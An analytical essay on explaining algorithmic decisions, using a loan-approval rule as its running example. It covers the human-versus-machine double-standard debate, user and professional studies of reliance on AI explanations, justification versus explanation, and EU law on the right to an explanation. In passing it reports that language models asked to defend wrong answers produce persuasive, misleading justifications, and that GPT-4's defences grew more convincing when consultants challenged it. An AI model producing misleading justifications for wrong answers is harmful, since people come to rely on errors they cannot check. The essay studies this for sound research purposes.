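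The follow-up experiments support the claim that people stick to what they have said, but what they had said was the result of the experimenters' trick. In the loan example, suppose an officer who normally applies the lender's rule, A and (B or C), refuses applicant (1,0,0) and tells the applicant that her credit history was too short. The next applicant, (1,0,1), also has a short history but has low debt. If the officer sticks to her stated reason, her explanation will become more accurate, but her lending will become worse because she will refuse someone the rule approves. Sticking to the reason doesn't help the first applicant either, since, as Peters says, a commitment can't change what caused a past decision.

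The argument from the rarity of criticism is even weaker. Loan applicants don't see each other's files, so a loan officer could for years excuse short credit histories in people whose accent she likes without anyone accusing her of inconsistency. Peters expects self-regulation to work best where other people check decisions, as in medicine and the courts.

The contrast also applies only to opaque models with separate explanation programs. A written lending rule, for example, governs future decisions more reliably than any loan officer's promise. Peters has shown that reason-giving can do something useful besides describing the past, and that people may trust a machine's reasons partly because they assume those reasons will do the same. Peters therefore wants people who receive such explanations to know that nothing makes the model follow the stated reasons in later decisions, even though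 knowing this might make them distrust an accurate system.

### The case for a higher standard

*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) defends the double standard. Its first argument uses the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. Software adjusted the plane's angle using a signal that came largely from one sensor. When the sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down. Saying only that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and acted accordingly would leave out the fact investigators most needed to know, that a single faulty part could produce the belief.

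Explanations of design matter for people too. If someone shouts insults because of a neurological disorder, we cite the disorder, not a wish to offend. But we can rarely trace a person's decision through the brain, whereas engineers can often inspect an algorithm and change it. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we are more responsible for what algorithms do, and should by default make them as transparent as we can without unreasonable downsides. Zerilli and colleagues also value transparency, so the two sides disagree mainly about how large those downsides are and whom a more technical explanation would help.

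The crash supports a duty to keep designs open to investigators after a failure. It less clearly supports a duty to explain the design to everyone an algorithm affects. Because engineers had designed the software, they could find the fault in a way that might not be possible with a trained network.

Their other argument deals with trained networks. Imagine an image classifier with 1,200 inputs that recognises dogs partly by computing

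x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅,

where each x is the colour value of one pixel. No ordinary belief, such as "dogs have four legs", corresponds to this quantity. Günther and Kasirzadeh call a network of this kind a *proper black box* and argue that we can't explain it in terms of beliefs and aims at all, so step 4 fails. Only an explanation of its design remains.

That is a good objection to the view that a human-style reason is always available. But an applicant would learn nothing from an explanation of the design, because it would contain the same formula. It is also unclear how many networks are true black boxes. Recent work on neurons suggests that people can describe many parts of a network in ordinary words, even if they can't yet follow how thousands of parts work together.

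Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that machines may be as transparent as people but rejects the charge of a double standard. Human minds are opaque in ways that are familiar, fairly stable and similar from person to person. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals, so their hidden processes could produce new forms of discrimination or, if some researchers are right, threaten human survival. Hill applies one standard to both, which is currently harder for machines to meet, and would not entrust decisions to humans whose minds were as varied and unpredictable as AI systems.

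The answer depends largely on which systems we compare. A lender that runs one fixed model treats identical applications alike, but a hundred loan officers may not. Hill's point is more persuasive when a system faces an unfamiliar situation, because a short list of plausible reasons does little to help us predict what the system might do.

People also rarely give reasons in isolation. As Peters reports, the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues that judicial norms and other institutional and social checks can make up for the limits of individual minds. An officer may not know her own motives, but her manager can question her reasons and compare her files. Zerilli and colleagues reply that appeals are restricted and that groups can accept poor justifications. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people were more willing to let a stranger go ahead of them at a photocopier if the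 stranger added "because I have to make copies". But this empty reason stopped helping when the stranger had twenty pages to copy instead of five, so the experiment is weak evidence about high-stakes decisions.

Maclure's point doesn't by itself favour human decision-makers. An institution can check a model too, and can rerun it on the same case with one fact changed, which it can't do with an officer. The comparison should be between an officer and a model under similar checks, since an unsupervised officer may have worse reasons than a well-audited model.

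### When stated reasons affect later decisions

Peters's contrast relies on the explanation coming from a program that can't influence the decision. But when a language model writes out a chain of thought, that text can influence the answer, even if it leaves out other influences. Step 4 in its present form therefore doesn't apply to such models.

For Peters, a stated reason must influence later conduct, not just one answer. If a model considers several applications in one conversation, the reason it gave for the first refusal stays in the text and could influence the second decision. If the next applicant gets a fresh conversation, the reason is gone unless the lender's system saves it and supplies it again. Developers could also train a model on its own stated reasons, which might make those reasons affect its decisions permanently. So whether a model can act consistently with the reasons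 it has given depends partly on how the lender has set it up.

To find out whether it does, researchers could adapt the choice-blindness experiments. They would have a model refuse applicant (1,0,0), ask it why, and keep the cases in which it blames her short credit history. It would then decide on applicants like (1,0,1), for whom that reason and the lender's rule point in opposite directions. The effect of stating the reason would be

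(share refused after stating it) − (share refused when nobody asked for a reason).

If the model refused 35% of these applicants after giving the reason and 5% otherwise, the effect would be 30 percentage points. The researchers would need to run the test within one conversation, in a new one with the reason on record, and in a new one without it. They could also add to the record a reason the model never gave, much as Johansson and colleagues swapped the photographs.

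The most important further comparison is with a case where the researchers attribute the same reason to an officer at another bank. If the effect is just as large, the model is following whatever it has read, and an email from the branch manager could easily change its decision. But if the model's own stated reasons influence it more than the other officer's do, and still do so when the manager wants something else, its explanations would help to predict its decisions in the way that Peters thinks human explanations do. Peters's contrast would then fail for that model, at least as a claim about predictability. Whether the model had made a commitment in Brandom's sense would remain a separate question, since people can't shame or sanction it as they can an officer.

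Loan officers would have to take the same test as the model for the two to be compared. In 2022, Peters knew of no study that had compared how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. Without one, a lender that found its model's later decisions were consistent with its explanations 70% of the time wouldn't know whether the loan officers it replaced had been more or less consistent.

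## How users and designers act on explanations they cannot check

People who can't check an explanation still have to decide what to do. The refused applicant must choose between paying off her debt and waiting for her credit history to lengthen. A loan officer who sees the model's recommendation must decide whether to overrule it. The officer may be able to check the recommendation itself, for example by rereading the applicant's bank statements, even if nobody can explain how the model arrived at it. Much of what researchers have found depends on whether people have the means and time to check the model's answer.

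### Users' own theories

People who receive no explanation often make one up. Researchers call these explanations *folk theories*. In 2015 Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 25 of them didn't know an algorithm was choosing the posts in their news feed. Some who had noticed that a friend's posts were missing assumed the friend had decided to exclude them. The researchers then showed participants all of their friends' posts alongside the ones the algorithm had selected.

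In a 2016 paper, Eslami and colleagues described ten folk theories that came up in interviews with users about how their social media feed worked. One was that the feed favours friends whose posts the user often likes or comments on, and another was that it favours posts that are popular with everybody. Users who saw hints of how the feed worked quickly developed theories and made plans based on them.

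Someone who thinks that liking a friend's posts makes more of them appear can test this by liking them for a week. The test is weak, because the friend may post more that week or the company may change the algorithm. Loan applicants have a harder time testing their theories, since each test may take years. Suppose a lender refuses someone with a low income, a short credit history and high debt. She hears that a friend got a loan after building up a long credit history, so she does the same. The lender refuses her again because her income is still too low. She may then abandon the theory that a longer history helps, even though it was partly right.

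### Radiologists and police officers

Professionals often have more evidence to work with. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent more than 500 hours over ten months watching 40 radiologists work in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. Each department used a neural network that gave results without explaining them, and the radiologists looked at a result only after forming their own opinion. In all three departments, the network's result differed from the radiologist's opinion in most of the cases observed.

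The chest radiologists, who were searching lung scans for small growths called nodules, regularly used the network's results. When the network circled a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring images, changed the contrast and looked at earlier scans. One doctor accepted two of three unexpected circles and rejected the third. Lebovitz and colleagues call this *AI interrogation*. The radiologists were checking whether the spot was a nodule, which they could often tell from the scan, rather than why the network had circled it.

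The breast radiologists mostly ignored their network. Each evaluated more than 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes on each patient, and found it harder to judge whether an abnormality was malignant than to find one. A mark on the image did little to help them judge malignancy, and one radiologist said, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it."

Radiologists in the third department estimated children's bone age by comparing an X-ray of the hand with standard pictures in a textbook. They had considered the task straightforward until the network's estimates began to differ from their own. They then doubted both the network and themselves, and could only guess which bones it relied on.

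All three networks were opaque, so opacity alone can't explain why only one department regularly used the results. The chest radiologists had detailed scans they could search for an answer, and they thought the extra time was worthwhile. Lebovitz and colleagues lacked full information on what later happened to the patients, so they couldn't tell whether ignoring the breast network led to better or worse treatment.

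The Dutch police had no evidence like a scan against which to check an algorithm's predictions of where crimes would occur. *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, by Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, describes how a new job, intelligence officer, emerged to make sense of the predictions. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, which the same researchers published in 2022 after 31 months of fieldwork, traces how the job changed. At first, the intelligence officers only passed the predictions on to police managers. Then they interpreted them, using their own knowledge to suggest why an area might be at risk. Eventually they decided what the managers should see, and substituted their own judgments for the algorithm's predictions.

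Meanwhile, other police officers increasingly believed that the algorithm was objective, although the advice they received depended more and more on the intelligence officers' opinions. They would have found it hard to correct this belief through experience, because if a patrol found no burglars at a predicted hotspot, the prediction might have been wrong, or the patrol might have scared the burglars away.

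### Data scientists who misread their tools

People who build models can use tools such as SHAP to explain them, but may misunderstand the results. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Some participants used SHAP, and others used a generalised additive model, which people can read directly because it adds up a separate curve for each feature.

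The researchers had planted six problems for the participants to find. For one, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. Programmers sometimes fill in missing values with the average, and here the change made the predictions jump at exactly 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the jump. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

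Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the names of the features, so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct charts, but considered it about as ready for use. About two thirds of all participants rated the model's readiness above neutral. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores for a single prediction represented, and 54.6% didn't understand them at all.

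Participants read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, which supports Rudin's case for readable models. But they over-trusted both tools, partly because the tools were popular. One said of SHAP that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". People may therefore misread even a model they can read directly. Participants with more experience of machine learning read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model.

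### Whether explanations improve decisions

Malin Eiband and colleagues tested in 2019 whether an explanation needs any content to gain people's trust. They adapted Langer's photocopier experiment, in which an empty reason helped a stranger jump the queue. Thirty people in three groups tried a prototype that gave nutrition advice with a real explanation, an empty one or none. The empty explanations produced levels of trust similar to the real ones, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

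How people act on their trust matters more than the trust itself. If an explanation leads people to follow a model's advice more often, their decisions improve when the advice is right and get worse when it is wrong. To be useful, an explanation has to help people judge whether the advice is right.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either someone's income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone, but none of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. Further analysis suggested this was because much of the extra reliance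 was on wrong predictions. Marusich and colleagues had expected accuracy to fall as the language became more persuasive, but it didn't, and the extremely persuasive explanations mainly slowed people down.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, studied 3,855 diagnoses made by 257 medical students. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

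Explanations can make even experienced people less likely to challenge a wrong recommendation. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment where 228 experienced evaluators screened nearly 50 entries to an innovation challenge run by MIT. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some also saw its written rationale. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the recommendation alone improved their decisions. Adding the rationale made them more likely to follow the recommendation, including when it was wrong, but didn't improve their decisions further. Correctness was measured against the judgment of four human experts, so a "wrong" recommendation is one that those experts disagreed with.

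### When an explanation helps people catch a mistake

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured how often people both rejected a model's wrong answer and found the right one. In one experiment, 100 students tried ten difficult visual puzzles, choosing the picture that completed each pattern. Twenty worked alone, and the other 80 saw the model's ten answers, four of which were wrong. Some also saw an explanation written by a language model, a heatmap of the parts of the image that affected the answer, or the probability the model assigned to each possible answer.

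The students who saw written explanations recovered from 16.2% of the mistakes (13 of 80), and those who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5% (30 of 80). Each group had 20 students, with four mistakes per student. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version of the paper was called "The Persuasion Paradox", and its abstract stated that fluent explanations systematically increase people's confidence in AI and their reliance on it. The more cautious revised version reports that the differences in recovery across the four groups with AI support were not statistically significant (p = .055), which means that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about one time in 18.

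Two differences between the groups also complicate the comparison. The written explanations came from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network built for these puzzles, so the two groups saw different models' mistakes. Besides confidence, the probabilities showed the model's second choice, which students could pick if they doubted the first. Students who doubted a written explanation had to solve the puzzle themselves, and those who worked alone solved only 24.6% of the puzzles.

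A smaller experiment with the same kind of puzzle separated the effect of the answer from that of the explanation. Twenty-seven students answered each puzzle three times: first alone, then after seeing a model's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed (3.66 to 3.61). The explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 without improving their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

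Written explanations did best on logic questions from the LSAT, the law school entrance test. Eighty students each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which again got six right and four wrong.

| Shown with the model's answer | Puzzles: agreed when it was right | Puzzles: recovered when it was wrong | LSAT: agreed when it was right | LSAT: recovered when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
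| Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Students who saw the model's explanations of the logic questions answered 72.5% correctly, more than the 60% the model itself got right. Those who saw explanations by human experts got 55.5%, and those who saw only the model's answer got 48.5%.

The reversal may have happened partly because students can compare an explanation of an argument with the argument itself, which is on the same page and also in words. To check a verbal explanation of a visual pattern, they have to translate it back into shapes. The probabilities were also less useful for the LSAT, because the model often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues point out that the task, the model and the quality of the explanations all changed between the experiments, so they can't say which of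 these mattered.

Earlier work supports the idea that the effort of checking matters. SmarterArticles describes five experiments from 2023 in which Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. They argued that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit. How much people over-relied on the AI depended on how difficult the maze and the explanation were and how much money was at stake. They suggested that the experiments in which explanations had failed to help may have used explanations that didn't make checking any easier.

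People are not good at choosing the format that helps them most. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) showed 50 people a language model's reasoning in six formats. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or broke the problem into parts, but a plain chain of thought helped them check solutions better. With one of the preferred formats, they wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of correct solutions, compared with 7.7% with the plain chain of thought.

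Many of these experiments make the AI wrong 40% or 50% of the time, so that participants have mistakes to catch. A lender probably wouldn't use a model that was wrong that often. If a model is wrong once in a hundred cases, staff get little practice at spotting its mistakes, so these experiments may overestimate how many they would catch.

### Showing how sure the model is

If explanations tend to raise users' confidence whether or not the model is right, designers could show the model's uncertainty instead. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that people working with an AI did better than either alone, but that adding explanations did not improve performance over just showing the AI's confidence. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing confidence levels helped people follow the AI when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong.

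This works only if the numbers are *calibrated*, meaning that the model is right in about 70% of the cases where it reports 70% confidence. ChatGPT-5's probabilities for the LSAT questions evidently weren't calibrated. Even with calibrated numbers, a loan officer looking at ten applicants with a score of 70% can't tell which three the model has got wrong. She would need other evidence, such as a recent change of job that wasn't in the model's data.

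A system can also use confidence to decide when to involve a person. Cohen and colleagues applied such a rule to the answers students had already given in the puzzle experiment. The rule kept the model's answer when its two highest probabilities were far apart, and otherwise used the student's. It would have got 69.5% of the puzzles right, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the probabilities, but it still needs to be tested with new people.

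Constant warnings are tiring, and people may learn to ignore them. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) describes a program that predicts whether someone is about to rely on an AI too much or too little, and shows a cue only if the cue is likely to help. In a test, people's reliance stayed well calibrated with fewer cues.

### Giving people something to check

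The LSAT result suggests designers should give people evidence they can compare with the case in front of them. A loan system might link each statement in its explanation to the relevant line of the applicant's bank records. The loan officer could then see immediately whether the model had confused the applicant with somebody else.

However, this only checks whether the facts in an explanation are true. To check whether the model used them, the officer would still have to change a fact and rerun the model. In *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Weld and Bansal proposed that explanations be interactive, so that users can ask further questions until they are satisfied.

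Asking a language model further questions may not help users check its answers. Walsh, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried to validate GPT-4's work on a business problem. The harder they challenged its answers, the more persuasive its defences became. Walsh therefore advises organisations to train staff to check a model's output outside the chat. Rerunning the loan model with a different credit history would be one such check, because the result doesn't depend on how persuasive an explanation is.

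### Considerations for and against

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller argued that decision aids shouldn't begin with a recommendation, because once people have seen one, an explanation mostly serves to justify it. His alternative, *evaluative AI*, lets the person choose which options to consider and supplies evidence for and against each one. A loan officer would see the evidence for and against both approving and refusing an applicant, then make their own decision.

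In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested a less radical version that still begins with the model's answer. They asked 125 high-school graduates to judge answers to Indian engineering entrance exam problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each participant saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's reasoning, a summary of the reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it.

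Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Their own figures contradict this, since the share was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw only the answer, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other groups. A different measure, the share of wrong answers that each group accepted, gives their conclusion some support. We can estimate it from their results because half the answers were wrong.

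| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

One-sided arguments made people accept more wrong answers, but also many more right ones. Only arguments for both sides raised the figures in the first column and lowered those in the second. With 25 people in each group, the differences in the second column could easily be due to chance.

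The best format also depends on how often the model is right, because arguments against its answers are most useful when many of those answers are wrong. People who saw the model's reasoning and people who saw arguments on both sides were equally accurate overall, at 60.4%. If the model had been right 95% of the time and people had accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, the group that saw its reasoning would have been right about 74% of the time and the group that saw both sides about 67%.

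A language model can write a convincing argument for almost anything. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) found that models asked to explain a wrong answer often made it look right by reframing the question or selecting details that favoured it. Two well-written arguments might therefore make a clear case look evenly balanced. Attaching a number to each consideration would help to prevent this. One such number is the *weight of evidence*, which for a fact e and a hypothesis h is

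log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ].

Suppose that 60% of borrowers who default have short credit histories, compared with 20% of those who repay. A short history is then three times as common among defaulters, so it has a weight of log 3 in favour of refusal. But if only 10% of borrowers default, a short history raises the odds of default from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, so someone with a short history still has a 75% chance of repaying. A loan officer who saw only the weight might greatly overestimate the risk of default. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) tested explanations of this type with ten machine learning practitioners. Most used the tool successfully but struggled with the starting probabilities, which in this example are 10% and 90%.

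### Withholding the explanation

The innovation challenge experiment suggests a simpler remedy, which is to show the recommendation without the rationale. Khanna and colleagues propose a compromise in which the system gives an explanation only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. They calculate that this would be worth 25–40% more than always giving an explanation. They based this estimate on a model of how the medical students made decisions and have not tried the policy in a hospital.

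*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues, to the contrary, that clinicians who understand how a model reached its recommendation can compare its approach with their own and sometimes improve their practice as a result. The bone-age radiologists wanted to make this comparison, and one said that they might disagree with the network if it was looking at the wrist bones. A faithful account of which bones it used would have given them a good reason to accept or reject its estimate. An unfaithful account would have been worse than none, because it might have led them to reject a sound estimate.

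Withholding an explanation is also easier to justify for some readers than for others. A loan officer can wait to see the model's rationale until she has recorded her own opinion, as the radiologists did with the networks' results. An auditor looking for discrimination needs the rationale, even if only as a hypothesis to test. The applicant isn't deciding whether to follow the model's advice, so there is little risk that an explanation will make her rely on it too much. The greater risk is that she will believe a false explanation and spend two years correcting the wrong thing.

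## What people are owed when no reason can be given

Suppose the lender uses a network with a billion weights and doesn't know why it refused the applicant. It could guess at a reason and send her a plausible letter. Or it could admit that it has no explanation and defend its use of the network anyway, perhaps by showing that the people it approves nearly always repay. It would then be trying to justify the refusal by showing that it was acceptable, which a lender might manage without being able to explain what produced it.

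### Justifying a decision that nobody can explain

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people subject to automated decisions need a right to a justification more than a right to an explanation. In their terms, an explanation gives motivating reasons and a justification gives normative ones.

Post-hoc methods are meant to give motivating reasons, but Babic and colleagues argue that they can't. They think we can still trust a system without such reasons. Doctors prescribe paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works, and patients trust it because of the trials and institutions behind it. Understanding a system also isn't enough to make us trust it. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, readable formula for allocating organs that is fair except that it marks down anyone who drives a red sports car, and people who understood it would trust it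 less.

On this view, a justification is an acceptable ethical case for how a system distributes benefits and harms. If Tom, a patient, asks why he is low in the queue for a kidney, the hospital should talk about need, the chance that a transplant will succeed and the years of life it would add. It might also hold that race must never count, whatever the consequences. Suppose 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, occupy the first 50 places, and 50 healthier black patients in their twenties occupy the rest. Tom, who is black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify that ranking, although a hospital that had assigned places by lottery might try to.

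Part of this case still depends on how the model works. The hospital can't assure Tom that race didn't count unless someone has established that the model doesn't use race or a proxy for it. Moral argument can't establish that, so an institution that offers a justification still has to investigate its model.

Babic and colleagues compare their proposal to an appeal court, which reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without asking what moved the judge. The comparison is imperfect because the trial judge wrote that opinion, while whoever defends the network has to write one for it afterwards. They also admit that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeal court, so what produced a decision sometimes matters. In an earlier paper on the explainability "bait and switch", Babic and Cohen insisted that people who ask for a reason want the actual one. The two papers are consistent only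 if the institution makes clear whether it is giving the actual reason or a justification written afterwards.

The lender might justify refusing the applicant by arguing that people with short credit histories and high debts often default, and that refusing them keeps loans cheap for everyone else. If true, this supports a policy of refusing people like her. But suppose the network actually marked her down for applying on a Tuesday. She has lost little, because a defensible rule would also have refused her. The next person to apply on a Tuesday, though, may have low debt and deserve the loan, and the lender's justification would hide the fault that led to his refusal.

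Babic and colleagues would require a justification where a system rations medical care, ask for none in high-speed share trading, and let people apply for one in the cases between. They also want people to write the justifications, because facts alone don't settle which values should come first. Even a well-argued letter from a chatbot wouldn't meet that requirement.

### Judging a system by its results

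In 2020 the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued that interpretability is only a means to other ends, and that people who insist on it may overlook better means. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes how she treats three of these ends. To form a justified belief about whether someone will repay a loan, a lender needs only a reliable model, even one that nobody can interpret. To avoid discrimination, auditors can compare outcomes across groups and correct any bias statistically. To combine the model's output with their own judgment, she thinks, staff need to know only which features the model considered. Buijsman doubts the last claim, because feature scores have done little to improve people's decisions in experiments.

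The claim about discrimination is the most useful to a regulator, but it is hard to test for loans. Suppose the network approves 60% of applicants from one district and 30% from another. The gap might reflect real differences in repayment or a fault in the network. To find out, the regulator needs to know how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, which the lender never learns because it didn't lend to them. The lender could instead lend to a random sample of the people the network would refuse in each district. This would put some money at risk, but nobody would need to examine the network's weights. If 90 out of 100 repaid in the second district and only 60 out of 100 in the first, the network has been too strict with applicants from the second.

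Taylor, who holds that models have no reasons to give, also recommends judging them by their outcomes. Taylor compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think. If automated lending consistently favours the rich, we have grounds to object without finding an unjust intention behind it. Taylor adds that a right has to be worth the burden it places on others, and that a full right to explanation would expose banks to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. Requiring only that an explanation exist in principle wouldn't help the people who need one, since they still wouldn't have it.

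Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well information about outcomes serves the purposes people wanted explanations for. It seems to serve some much better than others. A regulator can use approval rates to see that a lender favours the rich, but an applicant can't use them to decide whether to pay off her debt or to find out that a clerk mistyped her income. She is the person most likely to notice such an error, provided she can see the data the lender used.

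In 2019, Alex London compared opaque algorithms with medicine, where doctors often recommend treatments that have strong evidence behind them but no good account of why they work. London concluded that when we know little about causes, putting explainability ahead of accuracy can harm patients, for instance by leaving diseases undiagnosed.

That is persuasive for diagnosis, where the patient wants an accurate answer, but less so for lending. A patient and her doctor both want the treatment to work, but a model that predicts default accurately serves the lender, and may do so by refusing someone who would have repaid. The applicant also can't decline a refusal the way a patient can usually decline a treatment she doesn't trust. And a clinical trial tests what a drug does to people, while a lender's accuracy figures show only how well certain features correlate with repayment.

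### Planning and contesting

Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what Buijsman calls *informed self-advocacy*. People need to know how rules apply to them so they can plan ahead, and what happened so they can get mistakes and unfairness corrected. On this view, it matters that people can do these things themselves, even if a regulator working on their behalf would have achieved the same results.

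Buijsman connects the opposing arguments to John Rawls's idea that an imperfect procedure, such as a criminal trial, is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough. Other philosophers reply that a defendant is entitled to speak at her trial even if the court would have reached the right verdict without hearing her. A lender that correctly refuses an applicant but gives her no reason she can respond to has denied her something similar.

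Buijsman also argues that people who care only about outcomes should want explanations, because people can make poor decisions even with an accurate model. In one experiment, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with help from an AI system that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when it differed from the system's. In another, 181 recruiters assessed 44 job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

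These results show that accuracy isn't enough, but not that explanations would help. Buijsman accepts that explanations have mostly helped only when designed to make a particular task easier to check. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system led to better decisions despite all this, the argument from outcomes would give no reason to reject it.

The argument about correcting mistakes is stronger. An applicant may accept every fact in her file and still object to what the lender inferred from them. She might agree that her credit history is short but explain that she has just moved from abroad. She can make that argument only if she knows that her history counted against her. A lender could publish the network's purpose, error rates and known biases, which would let her object to its use in general but wouldn't help her dispute her own refusal.

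Buijsman's solution is for lenders to use opaque systems in supporting roles and avoid those whose output is more or less the decision, with a person left to approve it. A person must be able to explain the final decision without referring to the opaque system. For example, a network might flag payslips that look forged, while a loan officer checks the payslips and applies the rule A and (B or C). The officer could explain a refusal by citing the rule, and nobody would need to know why the network had flagged a document that turned out to be genuine. The lender would give up any extra accuracy it would have gained by letting the network decide.

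### A counterfactual as advice

If the lender keeps using the network to make decisions, it can still rerun the application with one fact changed and tell the applicant the result. "With low debt, you would have been approved" is true, checkable and something she can act on. It meets the forward-looking half of Vredenburgh's demand even if nobody can explain how the network works.

But it doesn't justify the refusal. Suppose a second lender records one more feature, D, which is 1 if the applicant lives in a district the lender favours. It approves people if and only if A and (B or C or D). The applicant lives outside the district.

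| Change to her application | First lender: A and (B or C) | Second lender: A and (B or C or D) |
|---|---|---|
| None | refuse | refuse |
| Low debt | approve | approve |
| Long credit history | approve | approve |
| Address in the favoured district | refuse | approve |

Both lenders could send her the same letter about her debt, and it would be good advice in both cases. But the second lender would have given the loan to a neighbour with identical finances who lived across the district boundary. Her debt and her address both affected the decision, but the letter mentions only her debt, which sounds more respectable. She would need to see the last row of the table to know that she had something to contest.

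Even the complete table doesn't show whether the lender should count debt or credit history. For that, the lender needs evidence about who repays and an argument that the rule treats people fairly. A good justification might also contain no advice. Babic and colleagues suggest that in an emergency a government could justify distributing scarce vaccines at random, and someone who loses a fair lottery can do nothing to improve their chances next time.

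Advice can also go out of date, because the lender may retrain the network while she is paying off her debt. A lender that expects people to act on its advice could promise to honour it for a fixed period, or at least warn them that the model may change. If it does neither, she bears the whole risk of relying on advice the lender chose to give.

### The right to an explanation in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. When the regulation allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, she can give her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. She can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation,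 partly because the regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruled that it does. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. When she asked how it had reached that rating, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received made her look very creditworthy, contradicting the assessment that led to the refusal.

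An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she was given for each factor, and the ranges that determined each value. The expert thought she should also receive a list of scores the same formula had produced over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice instead required the company to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because she couldn't understand them. The company must give this explanation however complex its system is. If it claims trade secrets, it must show the disputed material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

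Under this ruling, the lender couldn't meet its duty by sending the applicant a file of a billion weights, even though Erasmus and colleagues would count the file as part of an explanation. The right is meant to let her understand the reasons for the decision so that she can contest it, which is close to Vredenburgh's argument. A general defence of the network, of the kind Babic and colleagues recommend, wouldn't be enough on its own.

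Some post-hoc accounts would probably comply. The Court said that the Vienna court could accept information on how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual, which a lender can produce for any model it can rerun. The danger is that a true statement can omit a principle the lender actually applied, as a statement about debt would in the second lender's letter. To comply fully, that letter would surely have to mention her address.

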